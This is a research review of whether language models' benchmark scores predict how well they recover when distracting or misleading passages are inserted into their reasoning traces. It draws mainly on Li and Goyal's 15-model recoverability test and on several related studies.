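# Do benchmark scores predict how well language models recover from disturbed reasoning and use guidance?

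## What benchmark scores measure and what they leave out

Developers and buyers compare language models mostly by benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of problems that each model solves. In ordinary use, a model often works under conditions that those problem sets lack. Its instructions may be garbled, irrelevant text may interrupt its reasoning, or it may have to complete a stronger model's partial solution. Researchers have used several different kinds of experiments to study whether benchmark scores predict how well a model handles such conditions.

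A model with higher benchmark scores does not always recover better from disturbed reasoning, as two models from 2025 show. AM-Thinking-32B, from the Chinese property company Beike, has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and averages 82.6% on a group of mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B, from Alibaba, has about one-nineteenth as many parameters and averages 59.9%. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took problems that both models solve every time and inserted reasoning about a different problem into each model's working. AM-Thinking-32B still reached the right answer in 33.4% of cases, and Qwen3-1.7B in 98.4%. These two were chosen for their contrast from a comparison of 15 models, so they prove little about the other 13.

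### The making of a benchmark score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and treats a benchmark as a task plus a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A score directly measures only performance on the task, so a claim about the phenomenon needs a further argument. Psychologists, who face the same difficulty with personality tests, call the strength of that argument construct validity.

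Li and Goyal obtained the 82.6% and 59.9% by giving each model 1,507 questions from five collections: the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and the sets MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Each model received the questions in their original wording, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer usually puts before a user's message). It worked alone and tried each question 8 times. Software compared the final answers with the reference answers, and a second language model rechecked those marked wrong. The researchers then calculated the share of right answers in each collection and averaged the five shares. A benchmark score in this sense is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves alone from the unaltered prompt, averaged over several tries.

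Averaging the five shares gives small collections as much weight as large ones. Each AIME year has 30 problems, so 60 of the 1,507 questions make up two-fifths of the average. Those 60 questions also account for over two-thirds of the gap between the two models. AM-Thinking-32B leads by 36 points on AIME 2024 and 41 points on AIME 2025, but by only 6 points on MATH-500.

Repeated tries matter because a model's output is partly random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between single runs of the same model on small mathematics sets. With 30 problems, one extra right answer raises the score by about 3 points. Averaging several tries divides this noise by the square root of the number of tries. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points for 16 tries and 0.7 points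 for 64. By the same rule, it would be about 2.5 points for 8 tries, which is still a common number for AIME and is used in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three repetitions of the eight-try average for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 ranged from 42.9 to 47.5.

Scores also vary somewhat with test settings. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the developers' report on AM-Thinking-32B, gives scores of 85.3 on AIME 2024 and 74.4 on AIME 2025, based on 64 tries and a longer output limit than Li and Goyal used. Li and Goyal measured 80.4 and 77.9. Differences of this size cannot explain the opening contrast, but they can easily change the ranking of models whose averages are within a point of each other. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare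 results.

This procedure is designed not to disturb or help the model, because a uniform test makes models comparable. As a result, it doesn't measure how the model responds to disturbance or help. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, argues that current benchmark evaluations measure capability almost exclusively and neglect whether a system performs steadily when conditions change.

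### Reasoning traces and the training behind them

A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer, usually between markers that open and close a "thinking" block. The trace can be long. Qwen3-1.7B produces around 18,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt on AIME problems. The model generates each new token from the question and everything already in the trace, so anything in the trace can influence what comes after it.

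Models learn to write such traces through two kinds of training, often applied in sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to reproduce worked examples. This is a form of distillation when a stronger model, the teacher, has written the examples. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned AM-Thinking-32B on about 2.84 million examples. Qwen3-1.7B also learned from larger models, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says takes less computation than putting every small model through the full training process. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the small Qwen3 models received both supervised fine-tuning and "on-policy" distillation, in which the student writes the text itself and is corrected using the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

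Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version in which the model attempts each problem 16 times. A program compares the boxed final answer with the known solution or, for programming problems, runs the code against test cases. Each attempt then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which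 fits Ji and colleagues' decision to keep only problems that their model solved sometimes but not always. With this method, the AIME 2024 accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained purely by reinforcement learning, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards what a benchmark scores, which is a correct final answer that the model reaches alone from a clean question. Neither method, in its standard form, inserts outside text into the model's reasoning and rewards the model for handling it well, so that skill would have to arise as a by-product. It plausibly could, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero began during training to stop, write "wait" and recheck its own steps. But that habit may not extend to text the model did not write, and two models with equal scores may well differ in whether it does.

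### Outside text in a trace

Reasoning traces increasingly contain text that the model did not write. Many systems now run models as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that alternates between reasoning and using tools while keeping all its earlier reasoning in context. Search results, program output and error messages therefore appear between stretches of the model's own reasoning. Other designs let several models share one trace. Li and Goyal mention a large model that leaves routine arithmetic to a smaller one, and a human or machine overseer who writes into a trace to steer the reasoning away from something unsafe.

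Experimenters imitate these situations by pre-filling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply, leaving the thinking block open, and letting the model continue from there. The block might contain the first fifth of the model's own trace followed by a passage from elsewhere. This works because a language model continues whatever text comes before it, and nothing in the text marks who wrote which part. Software also uses pre-filling to switch off reasoning in Qwen3 models, by inserting an empty thinking block so that the model goes straight to its answer.

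Pre-filled text imitates tool output imperfectly. A tool's output normally reaches an agent in a marked block, which gives the model some sign that the text came from outside, while a pre-filled passage looks like the model's own thinking. Pre-filling may therefore be a harsher test than most tool use, though a fairly close match for systems in which several models write into one reasoning trace.

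### Disturbance and guidance

A perturbation is a deliberate change that leaves the right answer or the goal of the task the same. Researchers perturb the prompt, the reasoning trace or an agent's working environment. In a prompt to a customer-service agent, they might replace "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". In the trace, they usually insert a wrong or irrelevant passage. In the environment, they might make a tool time out or a database return its columns in a new order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with altered prompts and environments, and scores tool failures separately from harmless format changes in the environment.

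There is no strong reason to expect a model to be equally robust to reworded prompts, misleading passages in its reasoning trace, and failed tool calls. A reworded prompt is still a clear request, and the model can start reasoning from it afresh. A misleading passage competes with reasoning already under way. A failed tool call often produces an error message, and the agent can try again. Applying results from one kind of test to another therefore requires separate evidence.

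Guidance is correct help, such as the opening part of a stronger model's trace on a problem that the weaker model rarely or never solves alone. An experiment can supply guidance in a pre-filled trace, just as it can a distraction, but the model should build on it instead of ignoring it. A model could recover from every distraction by ignoring all outside text, but it would then gain nothing from guidance. If it instead continued from whatever text it was given, it would use guidance but also follow every distraction. Both tests are therefore needed to show whether a model can tell guidance from distraction.

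### Meanings of "predict"

A benchmark score might predict how models rank under disturbance, how much performance they lose, or whether a given model is ready for a given task. It can predict one of these without predicting the others. Suppose that rewording the prompts lowers one model's score from 80% to 60% and another's from 40% to 30%. The order stays the same and the first model loses twice as many points, but the relative degradation (the loss as a percentage of the clean score) is 25% for both. Rabanser and colleagues express the same comparison as a ratio, accuracy under perturbation divided by clean accuracy, which here is 0.75 for both models.

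The choice of measure can determine the result in advance. If a disturbance lowers every model's score slightly, scores before and after it will almost automatically be correlated, because both reflect the same ability to solve the problems. Li and Goyal reduce this effect by testing recovery only on problems that the model has already solved unaided.

A model is ready for a task if it meets the threshold that task requires, and a ranking does not provide that threshold. Depending on the task, even the best model in a comparison can fall short, or the fifth best can be good enough. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts unattended.

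Most claims that scores do or do not predict robustness concern the order of models. The underlying logic is an old one in the theory of measurement, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to language models: tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and more closely than they agree with tests of something else. The usual gauge of agreement in order is Spearman's rank correlation, or rho. It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, through 0, for no relation, to 1 for identical orders. Take four invented models:

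| Model | Benchmark score | Rank | Score under disturbance | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| X | 70 | 2 | 65 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 60 | 3 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 50 | 4 | 40 | 3 | 1 |

Without ties, rho equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of models. Here S is 4 and n is 4, so rho is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. With only four models, this apparently fair agreement is weak evidence, because 10 of the 24 possible orders give a rho at least as far from zero. Chance alone would produce such a result about 42% of the time.

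Testing more models makes it easier to distinguish a correlation from chance, but the improvement is slow. By convention, a correlation counts as distinguishable from chance if unrelated rankings would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. With four models, even identical rankings don't meet this standard. With 10 models, Spearman's rho must reach about 0.65, according to University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. With 15, it must reach about 0.52. A University of Washington table gives nearly the same values.

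Most comparisons of recovery or guidance cover 10 to 15 models, so they can detect only strong relationships. A weak result in such a study is poor evidence that no relationship exists. With 15 models, a measured rho of 0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is probably wider because this estimate assumes the models are unrelated. Six of Li and Goyal's 15 models descend from DeepSeek-R1, four by direct distillation and two by further training of one of those four, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 15 unrelated models would.

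## Recovery from a distraction placed in the reasoning: a test of 15 models

The contrast between AM-Thinking-32B and Qwen3-1.7B comes from a test that Li and Goyal released in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. The test takes problems a model can solve alone and inserts a distracting passage into its reasoning trace. Recoverability is the share of these problems the model still solves. They tested 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

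Li and Goyal write in their abstract that models with stronger benchmark results are "often more fragile under distraction". Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that benchmark performance does not predict robustness. If the first claim were true, a high score would be a reason for caution when choosing a model, whereas under the second it would be no guide to how well the model recovers. On the whole, the published data support the second claim better.

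### The procedure

Li and Goyal used two sets of problems that the models had already solved unaided. The shared set contains 200 problems that each of the 15 models solved in all eight tries. The individual set contains 200 problems drawn separately for each model, including some that the model had solved only once in eight tries.

For each problem, the researchers took a trace that had led the model to the right answer and cut it after 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its length, at the end of the nearest sentence (the insertion point). They started a new line with the words "Wait. Let me think", followed by a steer, which is text that the model did not write in answer to the question at hand. The steer was the first 20% of a trace that the same model had written for a different question. The model continued from there, and they checked its final answer.

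Suppose a model's correct trace on a question about divisors and its trace on a question about two trains are each 1,000 tokens long. For an insertion point of 40%, the model receives the divisor question, the first 400 tokens of the divisor trace, the transition phrase and the first 200 tokens of the train trace. It recovers if it then answers the divisor question correctly.

The test scores only the final answer, so a model can recover either by going back to its earlier reasoning or by ignoring the whole trace and solving the problem again from the prompt, which remains in its context. Starting again takes little work on problems as easy as those in the shared set. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model drops the distraction, and much less whether it can resume its interrupted reasoning.

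A model's recoverability is the average over the five insertion points. On the shared set, this average is based on 1,000 continuations, so the sampling error would be at most about 1.6 percentage points if the continuations were independent. The error is probably somewhat larger because the same 200 problems are used at every insertion point, but it is still small compared with the differences between models, which reach almost 70 points in mathematics.

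### The choice of distraction

Li and Goyal give several reasons for distracting a model with its own reasoning about another question. A model that continues the inserted reasoning will answer the wrong question, so nobody has to judge whether the inserted passage is wrong. The method also doesn't depend on assumptions about which other models might share a trace in practice. It takes little compute, since each test needs only one extra piece of generated text.

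Having the model write the steer itself also makes the test harder, because the passage matches the style of the rest of the trace and only its content shows that it doesn't belong. The transition phrase may add to the difficulty, since reasoning models write "wait" when they are about to correct themselves.

The results could depend on this peculiarity or on the length of the steers. Each steer is a fixed fraction of a trace, so a model that writes long traces also receives long distractions. To check for bias from the source of the steers, Li and Goyal repeated the shared-set mathematics test with steers from five other, randomly selected models. The average recovery rate over the 15 models changed only from 74.9% to 74.4%. R1-Qwen-1.5B changed the most, rising from 60.6% to 68.8%, and no other model changed by more than 5 points. AM-Thinking-32B recovered in 33.9% of cases instead of 33.4%,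 so its weakness is not specific to text in its own style.

They also doubled the steer to 40% of the other trace, using the individual set and insertion points up to 60%. Average recovery at those points fell from about 51% to about 47%, but the effect varied a lot between models. R1-Qwen-1.5B dropped from 36% to 22%, while Qwen3-1.7B stayed at about 72%.

In another of their experiments, the inserted text was the correct opening of a stronger model's trace for the same question. Every model still solved at least 98% of the problems it could already solve alone. The harm in the recoverability test therefore seems to come from the steer's irrelevant content rather than from the presence of foreign text.

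### Results in mathematics and coding

On the shared mathematics set, the 15 models recovered in 74.9% of cases on average. Every model had solved each of these problems on all eight tries, so the distraction made them fail about a quarter of the time. For coding, Li and Goyal tested 14 of the models (all but LIMO-32B) on short programming tasks from collections such as HumanEval and MBPP. Average recovery was lower, at 59.1%.

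The models differ very widely, which the averages do not show. The table lists eight of the 15 in order of their mathematics benchmark score, with all figures in percentages.

| Model | Mathematics score | Recovery, shared set | Recovery, individual set | Coding score | Coding recovery, shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 38.6 | 53.3 | 40.6 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 78.2 |
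| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 68.8 | 87.4 | 67.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 62.6 | 90.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 60.0 | 89.0 | 59.6 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 25.3 | 89.7 | 43.0 |

Models with nearly equal benchmark scores can recover at very different rates, which the scores alone would not predict. Qwen3-30B-A3B and AM-Thinking-32B differ by 1.5 points on the mathematics benchmarks but by 54 points in recovery. R1-Qwen-1.5B and OpenThinker3-1.5B are about the same size and have almost the same coding score, yet OpenThinker3-1.5B recovers nearly twice as often.

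Some models in the table also do not fit the idea that strong models are more fragile. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the second-highest mathematics score of the 15 models and recovers more often than 11 of them. R1-Qwen-1.5B has the lowest score and recovers less often than 12 of them.

Recovery is lower on the individual sets, averaging 53.8% in mathematics and 46.9% in coding. Much of this drop has little to do with distraction, because a model that solves a problem on one try in eight will usually fail it on another try even if nothing disturbs its reasoning. Li and Goyal break down the mathematics results by solve rate, the number of successes in eight unaided tries. Recovery averaged 32% for problems the model solved on one of the eight tries and 66% for problems it solved on all eight.

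The individual results are still a useful check on the shared set. The shared set contains only problems that the weakest of the 15 models always solves, so it is easy for all of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered on 87.8% of the shared problems but on only 65.9% of the problems in its individual set that it always solved, most likely because some of those are harder. Recovery on easy problems may therefore overstate how well a strong model recovers on problems near the limit of its ability.

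### Rankings by score and by recovery

Li and Goyal report how many places each model rises or falls between the two rankings, but not rank correlations. The correlations below are separate calculations based on their published tables. The last column gives the 5% significance threshold for each correlation, from the University of York table.

| Benchmark score compared with | Models | Rho | Needed |
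|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics recovery, shared set | 15 | −0.21 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics recovery, individual set | 15 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Coding recovery, shared set | 14 | −0.40 | 0.54 |
| Coding recovery, individual set | 14 | −0.17 | 0.54 |

None of the four correlations is distinguishable from chance. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.21 almost half the time with 15 models, and one at least as strong as −0.40 about 15% of the time with 14. The mathematics correlation also depends heavily on two models, LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, and is −0.02 without them.

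The 15 models form 105 pairs. In 58 of them (55%), the model with the higher mathematics score recovered less often on the shared set. The model with the higher coding score recovered less often in 61 of the 90 pairs with different coding scores (68%), which is more suggestive but still within the range of chance.

With 15 models, a measured rho of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.65 to 0.35. The data make a strong positive relationship unlikely, and a buyer would need one to use benchmark scores as a stand-in for recovery. It is fair to say that the scores do not predict recovery, but four weak correlations are not enough to show that stronger models are more fragile. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at the University of Texas and Honda, nonetheless cites the test as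 evidence that this kind of failure "can exhibit inverse scaling", meaning that it can get worse as models become larger or more capable.

The weak correlations are informative because the recovery figures are not mostly noise. Ranking the 14 models by recovery in mathematics gives nearly the same order as ranking them by recovery in coding (rho = 0.93). The two benchmark rankings also agree well with each other (rho = 0.87). Each measure is therefore consistent across two quite different kinds of problem, but benchmark scores and recovery barely agree with each other, as one would expect if they measured different properties of a model.

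The agreement of 0.93 could reflect how models handle this particular distraction and not a general ability to recover, because both recovery tests insert the same kind of distraction in the same way. The agreement also means that the coding results do not independently confirm the mathematics results, since nearly the same models appear in both, with nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Distraction at the start of a trace

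Recovery depended on where the distraction was inserted. On the shared mathematics set, average recovery was 55.9% at an insertion point of 0% (before any of the model's own reasoning), 76.7% at 20%, and between 80% and 81% at the three later points. All 15 models did worst at 0%, but the size of the gap varied widely. R1-Qwen-32B recovered in 21.0% of cases at 0% and 70.5% at 20%, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 97.0% and 99.5%.

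This is a little surprising, because a model interrupted at the very start has lost no work and still has the question in its prompt. Li and Goyal point out that models tend to open a trace by restating the question and rarely do much problem solving there. They suggest that the restatement anchors the reasoning that follows. The design of the steer probably makes the effect worse. The steer is the opening of another trace, so it usually restates that trace's question. When the steer is inserted at 0%, the trace then contains a restatement of the wrong question and none of the right one.

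Other research makes the anchoring idea plausible. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into a problem definition, a first cycle of reasoning, one or more cycles of reconsideration, and a final decision. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) examines models' habit of repeating the prompt. It measures attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token as it produces the next one, and shows that the repetition directs attention back to details of the problem that the model would otherwise tend to overlook. Putting a repetition back into the trace helped two reasoning models but made no difference to a base model without reasoning training.

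Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, offer a different kind of evidence that the beginning of a trace matters. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, so it includes problem solving as well as any restatement. In one experiment they began the trace with either a short, correct solution with the stated answer removed, or the same solution altered to lead to a slightly wrong number. R1-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one, and Qwen3-8B did so 71.4% and 37.0% of the time. An early error clearly lowers accuracy, but this experiment cannot show that errors do the most harm at the beginning, because it did not place the same error later in the trace.

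To test their explanation, Li and Goyal reran the shared-set test but kept the first paragraph of the model's original trace, so that a model distracted at the start would have its own restatement of the question before the steer. Average recovery at 0% rose from 55.9% to 84.5%. R1-Qwen-32B gained the most, rising from 21.0% to 74.5%. Averaged over all insertion points, recovery rose for 12 of the 15 models, and the overall mean rose from 74.9% to 86.2%.

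The paper states that average recovery in this experiment exceeds 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. But in its table, QwQ-32B averages 79.0%, slightly below its 79.7% in the original test, and Qwen3-32B averages exactly 83.5%.

The results at later insertion points are harder to interpret. A trace cut at 20% or later should already contain its first paragraph, so keeping that paragraph should change nothing. Yet average recovery rose by 9 to 11 points at 20, 40 and 60%, and fell by about 2 points at 80%. Some models changed much more than the average. At 80%, Qwen3-30B-A3B dropped from 95.5% to 66.0%, and LIMO-32B rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. With 200 problems at each point, chance cannot account for shifts this large, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The paper does not explain what. The same unknown difference may have caused part of the 29-point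 gain at 0%, but that gain is about three times as large as those at 20, 40 and 60%, which still favours the anchoring explanation.

The experiment also produces the best evidence for the claim that stronger models are more fragile. When the first paragraph is kept, the rank correlation between mathematics score and recovery, again calculated from the published table, is −0.67, which passes the stricter 1% significance threshold (±0.65 for 15 models). The higher-scoring model recovered less often in 77 of the 105 pairs of models. The correlation is still −0.66 without the two models that recovered least often. At the 0% insertion point alone, where the purpose of the change is clear, the correlation is −0.64, compared with −0.33 in the original test.

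That correlation is too large to dismiss, but it seems to reflect the models' size more than their benchmark scores. The six models with about 30 billion parameters generally have high scores, and they had the six lowest recovery rates in this experiment. Within each size group there is almost no correlation, with a rho of −0.12 among the nine models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and 0.09 among the six large ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, has a benchmark score of 79.1%, which is higher than those of two of the large models and close to those of the other four, but it recovered in 93.4% of cases, more often than any of them.

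Groups of nine and six are too small to be conclusive, and size may be a proxy for something else, such as how developers train large models. The correlation is also much weaker in the original test, which had no unexplained changes. The results suggest that, in this sample, large models were more easily distracted under one version of the test. Among models of similar size, the benchmark score did not usefully predict which would recover.

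### Limits of the test

All 15 models are open-weight and date from 2025, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about closed commercial models, much larger models, or models released since. The six descendants of DeepSeek-R1 are also not the only related models in the sample. Thirteen of the models belong to the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or QwQ lineages, and all but R1-Llama-8B are built on some version of Alibaba's Qwen. If models inherit how they handle distraction from a teacher or a base model, the sample contains perhaps five or six independent cases, and the significance thresholds above are too lenient. Li and Goyal used a separate set of training runs to test whether such inheritance happens.

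The test's most important limit is probably that it uses only one kind of distraction, a passage about a different question. A model that detects the change of subject can safely discard the whole passage. Recovering from a subtle error in reasoning about the right question is different, because the model has to identify the error before it can reject it.

Li and colleagues tested this harder case with three of the same models, using grade-school problems from GSM8K that each model had solved on four tries out of four. They cut a correct trace at 0, 25, 50 or 75% and replaced roughly the next tenth of it with a plausible but misleading version written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Without special training, R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 12.4% of cases, DeepScaleR-1.5B in 14.3% and Qwen3-8B in 14.7%. On the shared set of Li and Goyal, where the inserted text was irrelevant, the same models had recovered in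 60.6%, 82.4% and 85.9% of cases. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the problems and procedures differ. Still, the gap between the lowest and highest rates shrank from about 25 points with irrelevant text to about 2 with misleading text, so a high recovery rate in one test does not guarantee a high rate in the other.

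## Other tests of disturbed reasoning and why their results differ

Two other studies that inserted text into reasoning traces reached nearly opposite results. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that models recover poorly, and that larger models do worse than smaller ones after a short irrelevant passage. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models almost always recover, and that larger ones generally do so more reliably. Within a model family, larger models usually have higher benchmark scores, so these results bear on whether scores predict recovery. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much text the researchers inserted and where they put it.

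### Recognition without recovery

Yang and colleagues mainly tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and checked some results on two other families, s1.1 and LG's EXAONE Deep. Their 2,064 questions came from mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. They used four kinds of unhelpful passage. Uninformative passages were filler, such as a promise to work step by step. Irrelevant passages came from traces on a different question. Misdirecting passages solved a slightly altered question, for example finding p(6) for one polynomial instead of p(8) for another. Incorrect passages addressed the original question but reached a wrong answer.

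In one experiment, each model saw a question and a passage and had to judge the passage. The larger models recognised irrelevant passages almost perfectly, but all the models were bad at spotting incorrect passages, and much worse at it than at solving the same questions.

The researchers then placed the same passages at the start of the model's reasoning trace and let it continue. Accuracy fell with every kind of passage, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant passages were among the most harmful, even though the models could easily recognise them. The recognition task is easier in one respect, because the instruction raises the possibility that the passage is about another question, while a model that is already reasoning has to think of that possibility unprompted.

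Smaller models unexpectedly did better than larger ones in all three families when the steer was only the first 10% of an irrelevant trace. The smallest R1 model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. The larger models had started from a higher accuracy, so the difference was even greater when measured as the share of original accuracy lost. The pattern was weaker with 33% or 66% of the trace, and with the whole trace, models of every size did about equally badly.

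Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after a short irrelevant passage was inserted. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the right question only in the response after the trace, and in 5 it reached the right answer by chance. In 28 of the failures, the model carried on in the style of the inserted passage. In the other 2, it returned to the right question but made mistakes.

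The model rechecked its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked steps within the wrong problem. To recover, the model therefore has to compare its reasoning with the original question, in addition to having the habit of self-correction that reasoning training encourages.

### One altered step in a model's own trace

Von Recum and colleagues made much smaller changes. They tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and repeated the tests on 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's own correct trace at about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

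- another model added a correct next step
- another model paraphrased the whole trace up to that point
- random characters made the last step unreadable
- a Wikipedia paragraph replaced the last step
- another model added a step meant to be wrong
- another model added a false mathematical fact
- a single sentence that opened a line of thought on an unrelated topic replaced the last step

Every change except paraphrasing affected only one step, so nearly all of the model's earlier work was left unchanged. The model then continued eight times from each altered trace. It counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. In mathematics alone, each model produced 168,000 continuations.

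One problem is to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. After a Wikipedia paragraph about the end of slavery in the United States, R1-Qwen-14B noted the change of subject and returned to the problem. After a sentence about bias in machine learning, it briefly continued on that topic before returning.

Most recovery rates were close to 100%. An appendix lists them by model and insertion point, and the values are too finely graded to be shares of the 600 problems, so they are most likely shares of individual continuations. After the unrelated sentence, R1-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, recovered in 84.7% of cases on average over the five points. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions recovered in 97.5%, 96.9% and 97.7%. Nearly all of the improvement with size came between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

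Some large models were exceptions. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered in only 48.7% of cases when the unrelated sentence came at 10%, and in 80.4% when it came at 90%. This is consistent with the weakness that Yang and colleagues found in the larger EXAONE models. QwQ-32B's recovery rate fell from 96.6% at 10% to 87.7% at 90%.

Every model except R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered from an added wrong step in more than 91% of cases, wherever the step appeared. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps with some of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while R1-Qwen-1.5B's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

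These figures probably overstate how well models cope with errors, because some of the inserted steps may not have been wrong. The step that the paper gives as an example of an error, for the two-digit problem above, is correct. It gives the new number as 500 plus the original and as 12 less than nine times the original. R1-Qwen-1.5B rarely recovered from the longer misleading passages that Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues had GPT-5 write.

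A separate test in the same paper shows that a model can recover from errors without being good at finding them. R1-Qwen-32B located the first mistake in other traces on only 31.4% of logical deduction problems, yet its accuracy on the logic set after one inserted wrong step was 98.9%. Finding the exact step is demanding, and the two sets of problems differ, but Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Recognizing errors and recovering from them seem to be partly separate abilities.

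### Doubt as a recovery mechanism

Von Recum and colleagues suggest that models recover largely by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". They had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each insertion. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after irrelevant or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer.

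Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models kept to this more confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. Accuracy also fell. When the cut came at 10%, R1-Qwen-14B answered correctly in 81.3% of cases after a paraphrase, compared with 99.0% after another model had added a correct step. For R1-Qwen-32B, the figures were 83.2% and 98.8%.

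Faulty paraphrases may explain some of this loss, but GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so they probably don't explain all of a drop of 16 to 18 points. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still answered correctly at least 98.9% of the time after paraphrasing, at every insertion point, so if lost doubt causes the errors, it does so only in some models.

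Von Recum and colleagues tested the effect of doubt more directly by adding "Wait" after each insertion in the logic problems. This raised robustness to the unrelated sentence by 20.5 percentage points at the 10% insertion point and by 6.7 points at 90%. For the other six changes, the average gain never exceeded 3.3 points, partly because most models already recovered so often.

Yang and colleagues found a different pattern when they ended their passages with "But wait, let me think again." Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points after incorrect passages and full-length misdirecting ones, but by only 2 to 13 points after the other kinds. Even after the larger gains, accuracy was at most about half its undisturbed level. A general instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect. How much a cue to reconsider helps evidently depends on what the model has just read.

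Models can also recover without expressing any doubt. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of four models. On grade-school problems, three R1 models carried the error through the whole trace but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

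Phan and colleagues tested whether silent correction occurs because the models ignore the trace and solve the problem again in the final answer. They hid the question, leaving the models with only the corrupted reasoning, and silent correction still occurred. However, the models rarely corrected their own mistakes this way. On undisturbed grade-school problems, an R1 model with 8 billion parameters reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its traces and corrected about one in nine of these in the final answer.

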